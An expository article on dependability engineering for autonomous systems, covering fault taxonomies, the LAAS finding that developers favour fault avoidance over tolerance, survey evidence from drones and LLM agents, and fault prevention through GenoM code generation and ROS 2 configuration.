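# Dependability and robustness mechanisms in autonomous systems, and why fault avoidance dominates

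## How faults cause failures, and the four ways to deal with them

An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects and carries out its own actions with little human supervision. Examples include delivery robots, driverless cars, drones, planetary rovers and, more recently, software agents built on language models. Dependability engineering deals with how far people can rely on such systems. It began with ordinary computers. The electronic machines of the late 1940s and early 1950s had such unreliable parts that engineers ran units in pairs and compared the results, or in threes and used the majority result. The field's shared vocabulary goes back to a committee formed in 1980, and *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) is its standard statement.

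They define dependability as the ability to deliver "service that can justifiably be trusted". "Justifiably" means that there must be grounds for the trust, and a good record alone is not enough. Because every real system sometimes fails, they add a second definition as a criterion: a system is dependable if it avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than its users can accept.

Dependability has several attributes. A system is available if it is ready to work when needed, and reliable if it keeps working without interruption. It is safe if it causes no catastrophic harm to its users or surroundings. It has integrity if nothing alters it improperly, and it is maintainable if people can repair and change it. These attributes can conflict, as when a robot is very safe but seldom available because it halts at every shadow it can't identify.

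### From a dormant bug to a missing parcel

A wheeled robot, for example, carries parcels across a town and plans its routes on a stored street map. Code updates the map whenever the town council publishes a change, but because of a programmer's mistake, it writes street closures into a field that the route planner never reads. For months the council closes no streets, so the code that handles closures never runs and the parcels arrive on time.

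The faulty lines are the fault, which is dormant as long as they have no effect. Then the council closes a street for roadworks. When the notice reaches the robot, the faulty lines run and the fault becomes active, which means it produces an error. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. Here, it is a map that shows the closed street as open.

An error does not always cause a failure. The robot may have no parcel for that district until the street reopens, or a fresh copy of the map may overwrite the wrong entry overnight. But if the planner plots a route through the roadworks, the error has propagated from one component to the next. The robot reaches a barrier and stops, and the parcel does not arrive. The missed delivery is the failure, the point at which the delivered service departs from correct service.

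The chain continues one level up. For a pharmacy waiting for the parcel, the robot's failure is a fault in the pharmacy's supply. The same holds inside the robot, where the wrong map was a failure of the update component and an external fault for the planner. Whether an event counts as a fault or a failure therefore depends on where one draws the system's boundary.

What counts as a fault is also partly a matter of convention. The taxonomy defines a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error", and the earlier *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, by Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, explains the cautious wording. One can always ask for the cause of a cause, such as why the programmer made the mistake. The concept of a fault serves to stop this regress, and a repair shop will stop it at a different place from a developer.

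Now suppose the update code did exactly what its specification required, but the specification never mentioned closures, so the parcel is still missing. Avižienis and colleagues also count this as a failure, because they judge service by the system's purpose as well as its specification. The fault is then in the specification. They concede that people may dispute such failures and may recognise them only by their consequences.

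The taxonomy classifies faults from eight viewpoints, including when a fault arises, whether it lies inside the system and whether anyone intended it. The authors judge 31 of the 256 conceivable combinations likely and sort them into three overlapping groups. The map bug is a development fault, which people introduce while specifying, designing, programming or training the system. A worn motor is a physical fault. A dispatcher who types the wrong address causes an interaction fault. Faults also differ in whether engineers can reproduce them. Every closure triggers the map bug, so it is "solid". Most development faults that remain in large software are "elusive" because they depend on rare combinations of internal state and outside requests.

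Other literatures order these terms differently. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) adopts the definitions in ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765:2017, where an error can also be a human action that produces an incorrect result, and a fault is the manifestation of an error in software. In this usage, a programmer's mistake is the error, and it comes before the fault.

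### What each of the four means would do about the map bug

Fault prevention would have kept the bug out of the code. If the team had used a strongly typed programming language and defined a single "street status" that both the planner and the update code had to use, the compiler would have rejected a street closure written anywhere else. Prevention also includes improving how a team works, for instance by recording the faults found in its products and changing the practices that caused them.

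Fault removal eliminates an existing fault through verification, diagnosis and correction. For example, a tester closes a street in a simulator, sees that the route still runs through it, traces the problem to the unread field and repairs the code. The tester then repeats the tests, because a repair can introduce a new fault. Engineers can also verify a program without running it, by analysing its text or proving properties of a model of it. Fault removal continues after delivery, such as when a patch is sent out after the first complaint.

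Fault tolerance lets the robot deliver the parcel even though the bug remains. The system must detect the error and recover from it. For example, the robot's camera detects a barrier across a street that is open on the map. The system compares the camera image with the map, signals an error, and moves to a state that no longer contains the detected error. Error detection is therefore the first half of fault tolerance rather than a fifth means of dealing with faults.

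A system can recover from an error through rollback, rollforward or compensation, and the right choice depends on the fault. Rollback returns the system to a saved earlier state. It works well against elusive faults, because the rare conditions that triggered them will probably not recur. It would not fix the map bug, because yesterday's map also shows the street as open, and running the same notice through the same code would produce the same error. Rollforward moves the system to a new state, in which the robot marks the street as blocked and plans another route from its current position. Compensation uses redundancy, such as a second update program whose output can replace the wrong one. Engineers would have to build the second program differently, an approach called design diversity, because a copy would repeat the mistake. After any of these, the system may also handle the underlying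 fault by identifying the update component as the cause, shutting it out and getting street closures from another source.

Three units that vote on every result can mask a fault without a separate detection step. But this masking also hides the gradual loss of spare units, so practical designs usually add detection.

Fault forecasting estimates how many faults remain in the robot, how often they will cause failures and with what consequences, without changing the robot itself. Suppose that 50 trips a month run into a closed street, and that the barrier check and the new route save the delivery in 90 percent of them. That share is the coverage of the mechanism, and the expected number of failures is 50 × (1 − 0.9) = 5 a month. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the parcels contain. With a coverage of 98 percent, the expected number falls to 1 a month. This fivefold reduction illustrates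 why Avižienis and colleagues describe the influence of coverage on dependability as drastic.

Prevention and removal make up fault avoidance, the attempt to build a system without faults. Tolerance and forecasting make up fault acceptance, or how to live with a system that has some. The case for using all four is that each is imperfect. Development rules don't prevent every fault, so engineers also need removal. Removal misses some faults, and components bought from elsewhere bring their own, so engineers need forecasting. People still depend on the service despite these faults, so the system needs tolerance. Tolerance mechanisms can also contain faults, so engineers have to apply removal and forecasting to them too. In practice, however, a 2005 survey from the French laboratory LAAS-CNRS, *Fault Tolerance in Autonomous Systems*, found that developers strongly favour avoidance.

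### Flat tyres, obstacles and glare

The failures described so far began with a fault inside the robot. Many of the things that stop a robot are outside it, and roboticists call coping with them robustness. They use the term loosely. *On Fault Tolerance and Robustness in Autonomous Systems* (Lussier, Chatila and colleagues, 2004) starts from seventeen definitions that the Santa Fe Institute had collected from different sciences. If robustness means delivering correct service in any adverse situation, fault tolerance is one part of it.

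They therefore narrow robustness to mean correct service in adverse situations that arise from an uncertain environment, such as an unexpected obstacle or a change in lighting that affects the sensors. They use fault tolerance to mean correct service despite faults in the system's own resources, such as a flat tyre, a broken sensor or a software bug. The 2004 taxonomy instead defines robustness as dependability with respect to external faults. The narrower usage suits robots better, because a pram on the pavement is an ordinary event, and calling it a fault would extend the term to most of what a robot encounters.

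Robustness and fault tolerance still overlap, because the same mechanism can provide both. If the robot never received the closure notice, the barrier is an unexpected obstacle, and planning a new route is robustness. The same replanning is fault tolerance in the robot with the map bug, where the barrier exposes an internal error. An engineer watching the robot could not tell which had occurred.

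Glare is harder to classify. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, has investigated crashes involving Full Self-Driving, Tesla's camera-based driving system. The cars have a degradation detection system, which is meant to detect when the cameras no longer give a usable picture and alert the driver. According to an NHTSA statement quoted in CleanTechnica (2026), incident data raise concerns that this system fails to detect glare and airborne obscurants or to warn the driver appropriately. NHTSA reports that Tesla concluded an update might have affected three of the nine incidents the regulator had identified. In additional crashes, the system either missed the degraded state or left the driver too little time to react.

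Sunlight is not a fault, and a dazzled camera still works, so the problem can be read as one of robustness. But while the glare lasts, the image data are as wrong as those from a broken camera, and a mechanism that checks for this and calls on the driver is error detection in the strict sense. If the mechanism misses the glare, it contains a development fault. The taxonomy calls such a fault a "vulnerability", meaning an internal fault that allows something external to do harm, as a lack of shielding does with radiation. Lussier and colleagues concede that environment and fault are not always easy to separate in practice, especially in input and output devices, which include cameras.

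### Where an autonomous system makes its decisions

Developers of complex autonomous systems most often arrange them in three layers. The decisional layer, at the top, plans which parcels to carry, in what order and by which streets. The executive layer, below it, breaks each step of the plan into elementary functions and supervises them. It reacts quickly when a task fails and passes the problem up to the decisional layer when it has no solution. The functional layer combines sensors and motors into those elementary functions, such as following a kerb or braking. It has no symbolic model of the town, but it has to meet real-time deadlines. At the barrier, the functional layer reports an obstacle, the executive layer tries to steer round it, and when that fails the decisional layer plans again.

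NASA's Deep Space One probe flew with an architecture of this type. LAAS's version merges the upper two layers and places a checker beneath them, called a safety bag, which rejects any request that breaks rules fixed during development. It ran on several robots, including Rackham, a museum guide in Toulouse. One alternative, which Lussier and colleagues consider unfit for complex environments, stacks simple behaviours without any symbolic model of the world. Another treats the system as a group of cooperating agents, each of which does its own planning.

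The decisional layer sets these systems apart from ordinary control software. A decisional mechanism consists of knowledge about the domain and an inference procedure that uses it. The parcel robot's knowledge includes the street map, the duration and effects of each action, and the rules of thumb that guide the search for a route. The inference procedure is the search itself, which could plan just as well for a museum guide if given different knowledge.

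The 2005 classification of faults follows this split. Knowledge can be wrong, such as a map that shows a closed street as open, or missing, such as when a planner has no information that lifts can break down. The inference procedure can have design or implementation faults. For example, a planner might drop a deadline whenever two deliveries share an address.

Developers accept some of a planner's weaknesses on purpose. An ideal procedure would be sound (its conclusions are true under the system's assumptions), complete (it eventually reaches every true conclusion) and tractable (it runs in polynomial time, so computing time stays manageable as the problem grows). Many planning problems are too hard for all three at once, so developers give up some soundness or completeness for speed. If the search then stops before it finds a route that exists, the parcel stays in the depot even though all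 the code works as intended. Avižienis and colleagues call this a deliberate but non-malicious development fault. Such faults result from trade-offs, and people often recognise them as faults only after a failure.

Faults also arise at the mechanism's interfaces. Two components can each be correct alone but use different definitions for the data they exchange. If "arrived" means "at the door" in the planner and "within five metres" in the navigation software, the robot may release the parcel into the road, and inspecting either program alone would not reveal the fault.

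The other interface is with people. A dispatcher may override a good plan because it looks odd, or approve a bad one because the last hundred were fine. Avižienis and colleagues define trust as accepted dependence, so trust is misplaced when the dispatcher accepts more or less dependence on the robot than its dependability warrants. This mistake is easy to make with planners, because a plan that accounts for hundreds of constraints can look strange and still be right.

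### What changes with a learned component

Most of the faults above can be traced to a specific place, such as a false entry in the map or a faulty line in the planner. Faults in a learned component, such as a neural network that recognises barriers in camera images, often can't. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) explains that ordinary programs express their logic through control flow, whereas a network's behaviour depends on numerical weights that training derives from examples. Developers collect and label pictures instead of writing down what a barrier looks like, so the pictures partly serve as the specification. If they include no barriers in snow, they have the same kind of gap as the specification that never mentioned closures, and the gap stays dormant until it snows.

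A wrong output is also weaker evidence of a bug in a neural network than in an ordinary program, where any difference between the expected and the actual result points to one. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* notes that a misclassification does not necessarily imply a bug, because no network classifies every input correctly. Suppose the robot's developers accepted a network that misses one barrier in a hundred, and today it missed one. The error and the failure are clear, but the fault might be a gap in the data, a poor choice in training or just the error rate the developers had accepted. Someone has to adjudge it, so the cautious wording of the old definition fits rather well.

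Researchers who study deep learning systems have mostly tied the word "fault" to human mistakes. According to *TopoMap* (2025), Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019), in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, define a fault as an inadequacy of the component for its task, caused by a human mistake in development or training. They based their taxonomy partly on interviews with 20 researchers and practitioners, then put it to another 21 developers. For 13 of its 15 categories, at least half of these developers had encountered such faults.

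Many such mistakes are made before the program runs, and someone reading the finished network would see only its weights. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) sorts a selection of real faults under the same taxonomy. Seven concern hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the number of passes through the data; two concern the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces; and in three, the developers left out a necessary step in preparing the training data.

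The definition leaves out wrong outputs that no identifiable mistake caused, even though the robot hits the barrier in those cases too. The restriction makes sense for someone who wants to repair a network, because they can correct a mistake. But an engineer who designs the checks around the network has to account for every wrong output, whatever its cause.

The faulty component is even harder to identify when several learned components work in sequence. *SETA* (2026) warns that blaming the first component that broke its specification can mislead, because specifications are necessarily incomplete and a subtle error further upstream may have passed one. Its statistical method perturbs the inputs many times and checks, for each component, whether related inputs still give suitably related outputs (a slightly darker picture of a barrier should still yield "barrier"). It then measures how often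 each component breaks its specification in the runs where the whole system fails. A component that does so in a high share of these runs is a suspect, but this comes close to identifying a cause only where the specifications are sound and complete enough.

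## The finding that fault avoidance dominates

Lussier and six co-authors published *Fault Tolerance in Autonomous Systems* in 2005, a year after their paper on robustness. They had in mind robots for space exploration, elderly care and domestic service, which have to plan for themselves in places their developers can't fully foresee. They reviewed the dependability mechanisms in use at the time, then discussed planners and other decisional mechanisms, which worried them most.

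They concluded that developers had "largely privileged" fault avoidance. When developers did build in fault tolerance, it was mostly for hardware faults, such as a dead sensor or a jammed wheel. Few systems could tolerate a development fault, such as a bug in the planner. Developers also seldom estimated how often their systems failed or how much a given mechanism helped.

Lussier and colleagues added that developers rarely carried out even fault avoidance intensively enough. This is compatible with the main finding, which concerns avoidance's share of the effort rather than the total amount. For example, a team that spends four days testing its robot and none on fault tolerance clearly favours avoidance, but four days may still be far too few.

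### The recommendations, and what became of the one on learning

Lussier and colleagues wanted developers to build fault tolerance into the decisional layer as well, and to assess how well it worked. They also advised against learning in critical systems. If the parcel robot kept learning after delivery, for example, it would soon differ from the robot its developers tested. A network frozen after training is less of a problem, because developers can at least test it in the form in which it will run.

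For some years, industry mostly did without machine learning. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) reports a 2019 survey of developers in which only 12 percent of the cases used it. Rule-based algorithms, planning systems, and statistical and filtering methods still dominated, which surprised the researchers.

Practice has since moved far from the 2005 advice. Driverless cars now recognise pedestrians and other vehicles with trained networks, and missing a pedestrian is about as critical as a failure can be. In a software agent built on a language model, the decisional layer itself uses learning. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) defines such an agent by its use of a language model as a central decision-making component. Building one for a critical task goes against the 2005 advice. The worry behind that advice still applies,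 and checks around the learned component now have to address it.

### How good was the evidence?

The 2005 survey is a narrative review without counts, so "largely privileged" is the judgement of seven specialists, and another group reading other papers could have disagreed. Many of the survey's examples were research platforms, which have to work for a demonstration or a season in a museum. A company with thousands of robots in customers' homes may divide its effort differently.

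The authors also had an interest in the result, because they were developing fault tolerance themselves. Their work included FTplan, a component described in Lussier's 2007 doctoral thesis. Crestani and Godary-Dejean (2012) report in *Fault Tolerance in Control Architectures for Mobile Robots* that it handles some planning faults and proposes alternative plans. People who build fault tolerance are well placed to notice that others don't, but they are also likely to think there is too little of it, however much exists.

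The word "privileged" is also ambiguous. It could refer to the number of research papers, the mechanisms present in finished systems, or the hours and money that developers spend, and these may not agree. Later surveys give some idea of the first two but almost none of the third.

### Eleven robot architectures

Crestani and Godary-Dejean compared eleven control architectures and frameworks for robots, including the LAAS architecture and Remote Agent, the NASA software that flew on Deep Space One. For each, they recorded how it detects, diagnoses and recovers from faults, and whether its design process includes fault forecasting.

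All eleven offer some form of fault tolerance. Crestani and Godary-Dejean name only two that add fault removal: the LAAS architecture and ORCCAD, a framework for writing robot controllers. Their descriptions suggest a third, PROCOSA, which represents the robot's behaviour as a Petri net (a diagram of states and transitions with a precise mathematical meaning) so that developers can verify some of its properties. Whether the number is two or three, counting entries alone would suggest that fault tolerance is common practice and fault removal is rare.

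Architecture descriptions can be misread because they show fault tolerance more readily than testing or fault prevention. Tolerance has to be part of the running software, so it appears in the description. Testing happens in simulators and on test tracks, and a thoroughly tested robot can have the same architecture as an untested one. Prevention is also partly hidden. Crestani and Godary-Dejean observe that building software from components already serves fault prevention, and several of the eleven are built that way.

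They cite the poor quality of existing fault tolerance as evidence that developers neglect it. In most of the architectures, fault-detection code is scattered through the program without an overall plan. Only two of the eleven have a diagnosis mechanism that is explained in the literature. The most common recovery method is to put the robot into a safe state, which protects bystanders but leaves its task unfinished. In their assessment, none of the architectures offers recovery at every level, from retrying a single action to replanning and calling in a human operator.

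Fault forecasting is the least common approach. Nine architectures have no forecasting step, Remote Agent "perhaps" has one, and only COTAMA FFT certainly does. Crestani and Godary-Dejean consider this step indispensable because designers can detect a fault only if they have first realised that it could occur.

This is useful support for the 2005 survey, but it isn't independent. Crestani and Godary-Dejean take their list of detection mechanisms from Lussier and colleagues, and COTAMA FFT comes from Crestani and Godary-Dejean's own university. Like Lussier and colleagues, they were comparing the field with something they had built.

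### Counting papers on drones

A much larger body of evidence comes from research on drones. Zhang, Furqan and colleagues (2025), in *Dependability of UAV-Based Networks and Computing Systems*, searched five databases for work published between January 2015 and July 2024. They found 1,848 articles, kept 458 and sorted the techniques in them by the four means, citing the 2004 taxonomy. They conclude that prevention is the most common, detection and recovery are also common, and researchers have explored removal and forecasting less.

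The review lists the papers under each technique but gives no totals. The totals below count each paper once per category. Some papers appear in several categories and some in none, so the column does not add up to 458.

| Means | Papers | Techniques listed under it |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 234 | energy- and resource-aware design (189); trajectory and collision-avoidance planning (73) |
| Tolerance | 141 | network topology (49); redundant architecture (47); error detection (30); recovery (26) |
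| Removal | 40 | testing and verification (27); diagnosis (13); correction (3); checking that a repair broke nothing else (0) |
| Forecasting | 38 | probabilistic evaluation (31); ranking of risks (8) |

Fault prevention and fault removal together account for 270 different papers, nearly twice as many as fault tolerance. This appears to confirm the 2005 finding and add numbers to it.

The review uses "prevention" more broadly than the 2004 taxonomy, where it means keeping faults out in the first place. A typical paper in the largest group describes how a drone with a low battery hands its computing tasks to a server on the ground. A typical paper in the other group describes how a drone changes course around a moving obstacle. Both techniques are used in flight, and neither makes a bug in the drone's software less likely. Zhang and colleagues defend the grouping by arguing that these techniques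 stop a drone from running out of power or hitting something, which is reasonable if an empty battery counts as a fault. But Lussier and colleagues would have called much of this work robustness, since wind, obstacles and changing demands come from the environment.

The result depends heavily on this choice. Without the energy papers, prevention and removal together fall from 270 papers to 111, fewer than the 141 on tolerance. Without the trajectory papers as well, only the 40 on removal remain. Excluding all of these papers is extreme, because some of the methods in the energy papers are also meant to keep hardware from overheating, which does prevent physical faults. The tolerance count has the same problem to a lesser degree. Rearranging a network of drones when a building blocks the signal is arguably robustness too, and without the papers on network topology, tolerance drops to 98. The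 review's totals are too close and its categories too loose to establish whether avoidance or tolerance leads.

The low count for removal fits the remark that developers don't carry avoidance far enough. None of the 458 papers checks whether a repair has broken something that worked before, which Zhang and colleagues call a significant gap. But with so little removal, the supposed dominance of avoidance rests on prevention, the category whose contents are most doubtful in this review.

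Even 40 may be too high. Under testing, the review lists image collections for recognising pedestrians and jellyfish, which help people evaluate a recognition program but don't by themselves remove a fault from a drone. Under diagnosis, it includes monitoring of equipment in service, which could equally be classed as fault tolerance.

The search probably missed a good deal of research on testing. An article had to match a term such as "edge computing" or "network system" and another such as "reliability", "robustness" or "fault-tolerance". "Testing" and "verification" were not among the terms. The search could easily have missed a paper on testing a drone's flight controller if the paper didn't mention networks or computing systems. The review is therefore better evidence about research on networked drones than about drone software in general.

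### Where testing leads

Research on language-model agents puts much more emphasis on testing and assurance. Of the 355 papers in the main collection of Ge and colleagues, 215 (about 61 percent) deal with testing and assurance and 127 with architecture and design, while the fewest deal with requirements. Some papers fall into more than one category. By comparison, fault removal appears in 9 percent of the drone papers.

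These shares are not directly comparable, because Ge and colleagues sort papers by stage of development. Their testing stage includes both the search for faults, which is removal, and benchmarks that measure how often an agent succeeds, which are closer to forecasting. Their maintenance stage combines permanent repairs with rollback, a form of tolerance. Still, removal would probably remain a major topic however one sorted the papers. The collection is also very recent, with 326 of the papers dated 2025 or 2026, so it describes a young field in which people are still learning what their systems do.

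Some reviews of research on driverless vehicles cover only one activity. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) covers part of fault removal, and it cites other surveys on finding critical traffic scenarios and on testing in simulators. There is enough work on removal to fill several surveys, but reviews of one activity can't show how much there is compared with work on tolerance.

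Fault avoidance hardly dominates in swarm robotics. A swarm consists of many simple robots that coordinate without a central controller, and researchers have traditionally expected it to keep working when some of them fail. According to *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (2025), swarm studies usually rely on this passive tolerance, while those that focus on fault tolerance develop dedicated mechanisms. The balance between the four means seems to depend a good deal on the kind of machine, so a single conclusion about all autonomous systems obscures these differences.

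### Which faults the tolerance is for

The claim that fault tolerance targets hardware has held up better. In swarm robotics, researchers usually study permanent faults, such as electromechanical failures. Extensions of this work still concern hardware. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) proposes predicting gradual wear in sensors and motors so that a robot can return for maintenance in time, and describes such wear as absent from the earlier literature on fault-tolerant swarms.

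Crestani and Godary-Dejean found much the same in single robots. Monitoring for diagnosis, the approach with the most publications, mainly detects hardware faults. Methods borrowed from control engineering cope well with a bad sensor or motor, but they can't deal with faults in high-level knowledge, such as the parcel robot's wrong map. In the drone review, the two largest groups under tolerance keep a service going when links or units fail. A few of the drone papers are exceptions that deal with detecting software anomalies.

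Language-model agents are a harder test of the third conclusion, about development faults, because they have no mechanical parts to fail and most of what goes wrong comes from their decisions. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. In 31 percent of the runs, something flagged that the work had gone off course, but no response removed the error. Returning the agent to its state before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. It would not have been enough in 56, because the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have carried out again.

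Wang and colleagues conclude that developers mostly build controls that would not have reached these faults. Lussier and colleagues wrote something similar about planners. The evidence from Wang and colleagues is limited, however, because a language model annotated the 95 cases, with high confidence in only 38. And since every run in the sample had failed, the study can't show how often a control caught an error and saved the task.

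### Is there still no culture of measurement?

In 2012, Crestani and Godary-Dejean were still asking for common metrics, realistic test scenarios and something like a certified figure for fault coverage. The drone papers show some progress. Thirty-one of them estimate the probability of faults or failures, often with Markov models, which represent a system as a set of states with a probability for each transition. But these papers are only 7 percent of the collection, and a calculation based on assumed failure rates can't be more accurate than those rates.

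The conclusion is most out of date in research on language-model agents, where benchmarks are routine. Some of this research has also adopted the methods of classical dependability. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) studies agents that use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. The researchers inject faults at that connection, so that results arrive late, with the wrong content or not at all, and they vary how long the faults persist. Engineers have long tested computers in much the same way, and the study uses their definitions of fault and failure. Researchers now measure a great deal, but mostly under controlled conditions, and Ge and colleagues point out that evidence from real engineering work and sustained operation remains scarce.

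### Papers and products

Almost all of these counts cover published research, which is a poor guide to what developers deploy. The drone review included only work with new methods, frameworks or experimental insights. A manufacturer that runs the same tests before every release, or a team that follows a strict coding standard, has nothing new to report. Fault avoidance may therefore be more common in industry than in the literature. The counts may also overstate the use of recovery mechanisms, since an architecture may offer one that nobody switches on.

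The sources contain little about deployed systems. Crestani and Godary-Dejean report that spacecraft and aircraft often carry a lot of redundant hardware because their designers don't trust tolerance built into the control architecture. So tolerance is not neglected in some of the most critical machines in service, but it consists largely of spare equipment, as one would expect from the 2005 survey. The developers questioned for *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* had successfully built safety-critical systems with a substantial degree of autonomy, which suggests that their mix of methods was adequate for the systems of 2019. Those systems seldom contained a learned component, so their success is weak evidence that the same methods are adequate for systems that do.

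## Preventing faults through architecture, generated code and specifications

The layered architectures described earlier prevent some faults because they divide a robot's software into modules. A module that only follows a kerb is small enough for one programmer to understand completely. Developers can reuse it if it worked in last year's robot, where a season on the streets has exposed many of its bugs. If other modules can reach it only through a defined interface, a programmer who rewrites its internal code is less likely to break the route planner.

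When modules are integrated, the assumptions each programmer made about the rest of the robot can conflict. For example, two modules may define "arrived" differently.

### Two models of one delivery

The planner and the executive layer both need a model of what the robot can do, and two sensible models can be inconsistent. Suppose the planner's model lists "deliver" as an action that takes six minutes and ends with the parcel gone. The executive's model of the same action is a procedure: drive to the door, ring, and if nobody answers, wait five minutes and ring again, up to twice. With a slow customer, the delivery can take sixteen minutes. The executive reports no problem, because in its model a second or third ring is part of a normal delivery, but the planner's timetable is now wrong, and so is its estimate of the battery charge left for the way home.

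A single model for both layers would remedy this semantic mismatch, but the layers need different levels of detail. The planner needs a coarse model because every retry it has to consider makes the search larger. The executive needs a detailed model, with instructions for cases such as a door that stays shut. Developers who keep two models for this reason also have to keep them consistent.

The same difficulty affects the handling of failures. *A skill fault model for autonomous systems* describes a trend towards placing a "skill" layer between the decisional and functional layers to turn the planner's objectives into elementary actions. Each layer may detect and react to failures in its own way, and no generic technique guarantees that these ways are compatible. For example, the functional layer might reverse the robot away from a blocked kerb while the layer above keeps ordering it forward.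 The paper proposes a common model of how skills fail and applies it to a real drone.

### What a GenoM developer declares, and what the tool generates

GenoM, a tool that LAAS has developed since the mid-1990s, generates the code that connects a module's algorithms to each other and to the rest of the robot. *GenoM3 Templates* (Foughali, Ingrand and Mallet, 2018) explains its third version using a small drone as an example. One of the drone's five modules receives a target position and computes intermediate positions on the way there.

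The developer first declares the module's ports, through which it reads the drone's estimated position and writes the desired one. The developer next declares the data that the module's algorithms share, such as the planned trajectory, and the tasks that run the algorithms. One task runs every five milliseconds and produces the next position, while another plans on request. The developer then lists the services that other modules can request. The "goto" service takes a position and a heading, rejects any height that isn't above zero, and interrupts an earlier goto still running.

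Finally, the developer splits each service into short C or C++ functions, called codels. For each codel, the declaration gives the data it reads and writes, the codels that may follow it, and its worst-case running time. The longest step of goto, planning the path, takes about 2.5 milliseconds.

GenoM checks the declaration for inconsistencies and combines it with a template to produce the rest of the module. The developer gets empty codels with the right parameters and fills in the algorithms. The generated code receives requests, sends reports, steps from one codel to the next and locks shared data.

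The locks are the clearest example of how this prevents faults. Both goto and the five-millisecond task use the trajectory. Without a lock, the task might read a trajectory that goto has only half replaced, and the drone would head for a position on neither the old trajectory nor the new one. This would happen only when the two ran at the same moment, so testers could easily miss it. Since the declarations show that both codels use the trajectory, the generated code never lets them run at the same time. The drone's software has 13 tasks and more than 65 codels, and a programmer who placed the locks by hand would have to get every such pair right.

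The codels also never call the communication software directly, so developers can move a module to another communication system by switching templates, without introducing new faults into the algorithms. Other templates turn the same declaration into models for formal verification. *Verification of Autonomous Robots* attributes this capability to GenoM's rigorous specification and clear semantics.

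Many faults remain possible. The planning codel can still compute a path through a wall, and the height check accepts a height of one kilometre. A developer can forget to declare that one service interrupts another, or put a whole service into a single codel and lose most of the benefit. Foughali and colleagues measured the worst-case times by running the modules, so a rare slow case may exceed them. A bug in a template would appear in every module generated from it, although repairing the template would fix all of them.

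Foughali and colleagues demonstrate the method on the drone and an outdoor rover, but they don't count faults or compare the result with hand-written modules. The case for code generation therefore depends mainly on reasoning about how it works. This reasoning is strong for locks, because the programmer no longer does the step where the mistake would occur.

### ROS 2 and the faults that types miss

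The Robot Operating System (ROS) is a more widely used way to build robots from modules. Its modules, called nodes, publish messages on named topics, and any node can subscribe to a topic. Each message has a type, so a node that reads positions can rely on receiving a set of coordinates, but the type doesn't specify much of what the receiving node depends on.

*Understanding Misconfigurations in ROS* (Canelas, Schmerl and colleagues, 2024) collected 67,189 questions from a ROS help forum and, after filtering and sampling, analysed 228 of them in detail. In one case, a developer mistyped a topic name as "imu_data" when the sensor published on "imu/data". The two programs were otherwise fine, but the subscriber never received any messages. A message's type doesn't show whether a rotation rate is in degrees or radians per second, or whether an image is in colour. GenoM would not necessarily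 help with units either, since goto in the drone example takes its coordinates as plain numbers.

Canelas and colleagues sorted misconfigurations into 12 categories with 50 subcategories. They searched research from 2018 to 2022 for tools that detect them and found none for 27 subcategories, including all those related to timing. Their search left out general-purpose testing, which could in principle expose any of these faults. The other 23 subcategories can't all be counted as solved, because a tool that covers one may work only for certain robots. Earlier bug studies they cite attribute 27 percent of bugs in driverless-car software and about 20 percent in two drone programs to misconfiguration.

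Only 37 of the 228 questions named a version of ROS, and most of the others probably concerned ROS 1. Canelas and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to ROS 2 because the architectures are similar. ROS 2 also adds a source of configuration faults, its quality-of-service settings. For each publisher and subscriber, these settings control, for example, whether lost messages are resent and how many messages are kept in a queue. According to ROS's *Quality of Service settings*, a publisher and a subscriber connect only if the publisher offers at least the quality of service that the subscriber requests.

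Publisher and subscriber settings can be compatible but still wrong for the task. *A Numerically-Robust ROS 2 Port of iG-LIO* (2026) describes moving a program that estimates a robot's position from a laser scanner and a motion sensor to ROS 2. The developers left the mathematics unchanged, yet the program crashed with invalid numbers. They traced one of two causes to the subscriber's settings, which allowed message loss and kept only the last five messages. The publisher offered reliable delivery, so the two were compatible and could connect, but motion samples disappeared or arrived out of order whenever the program fell behind. The developers switched to reliable delivery with a queue of 2,000 samples and added a check that rejects impossible time steps.

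Some of these faults can be detected before the robot runs. Lee, Kang and Park (2025), in *Dependency Chain Analysis of ROS 2 DDS QoS Policies*, derived 41 rules about how the settings depend on one another. For instance, reliable delivery achieves little if the publisher keeps too few old messages to resend. Their tool, QoS Guard, checks configuration files against the rules offline. It would probably have missed the motion-sensor fault, because the developers set that queue's length in program code, and the right length depended on how quickly the program processed its data.

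Correct settings may not be enough on a busy network. *The Three Dimensions of ROS 2 Middleware* (2026) points out that they lose their effect when ROS 2 hands messages to the operating system and the network. Urgent messages can then wait behind unimportant ones on a congested wireless link.

### When language models write the robot's code

Developers now also use language models to generate code, without GenoM's fixed templates. *ROSTrans* (Zhao, Shao et al., 2026) measures how well this works for moving ROS 1 programs to ROS 2. Its 108 tasks came mostly from open-source robot software, with key parts of the code removed. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, had five attempts at each task and had to supply the ROS 2 version in a single reply each time. The researchers built each program, started its nodes and tested how they communicated.

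On a single attempt, the best model solved 10.9 percent of the tasks and the worst 5.7 percent. Of all 3,237 attempts, 26 percent failed to build, and 56.5 percent built but failed when they ran. A developer who checked only that the code compiled would have accepted that second group. In one example, the original program requested a list of albums and then the titles on each album. The model's version used valid ROS 2 commands but made only one request, an error that a compiler cannot detect.

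The compiler caught faults in other cases. With C++, 46 percent of attempts failed at the build stage and 10.2 percent passed. With Python, which doesn't need compiling, 93 percent failed at runtime and 5.5 percent passed. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the language affects the stage at which a failure appears rather than whether it occurs. Build failures are still useful, because a program that doesn't build can't run on a robot.

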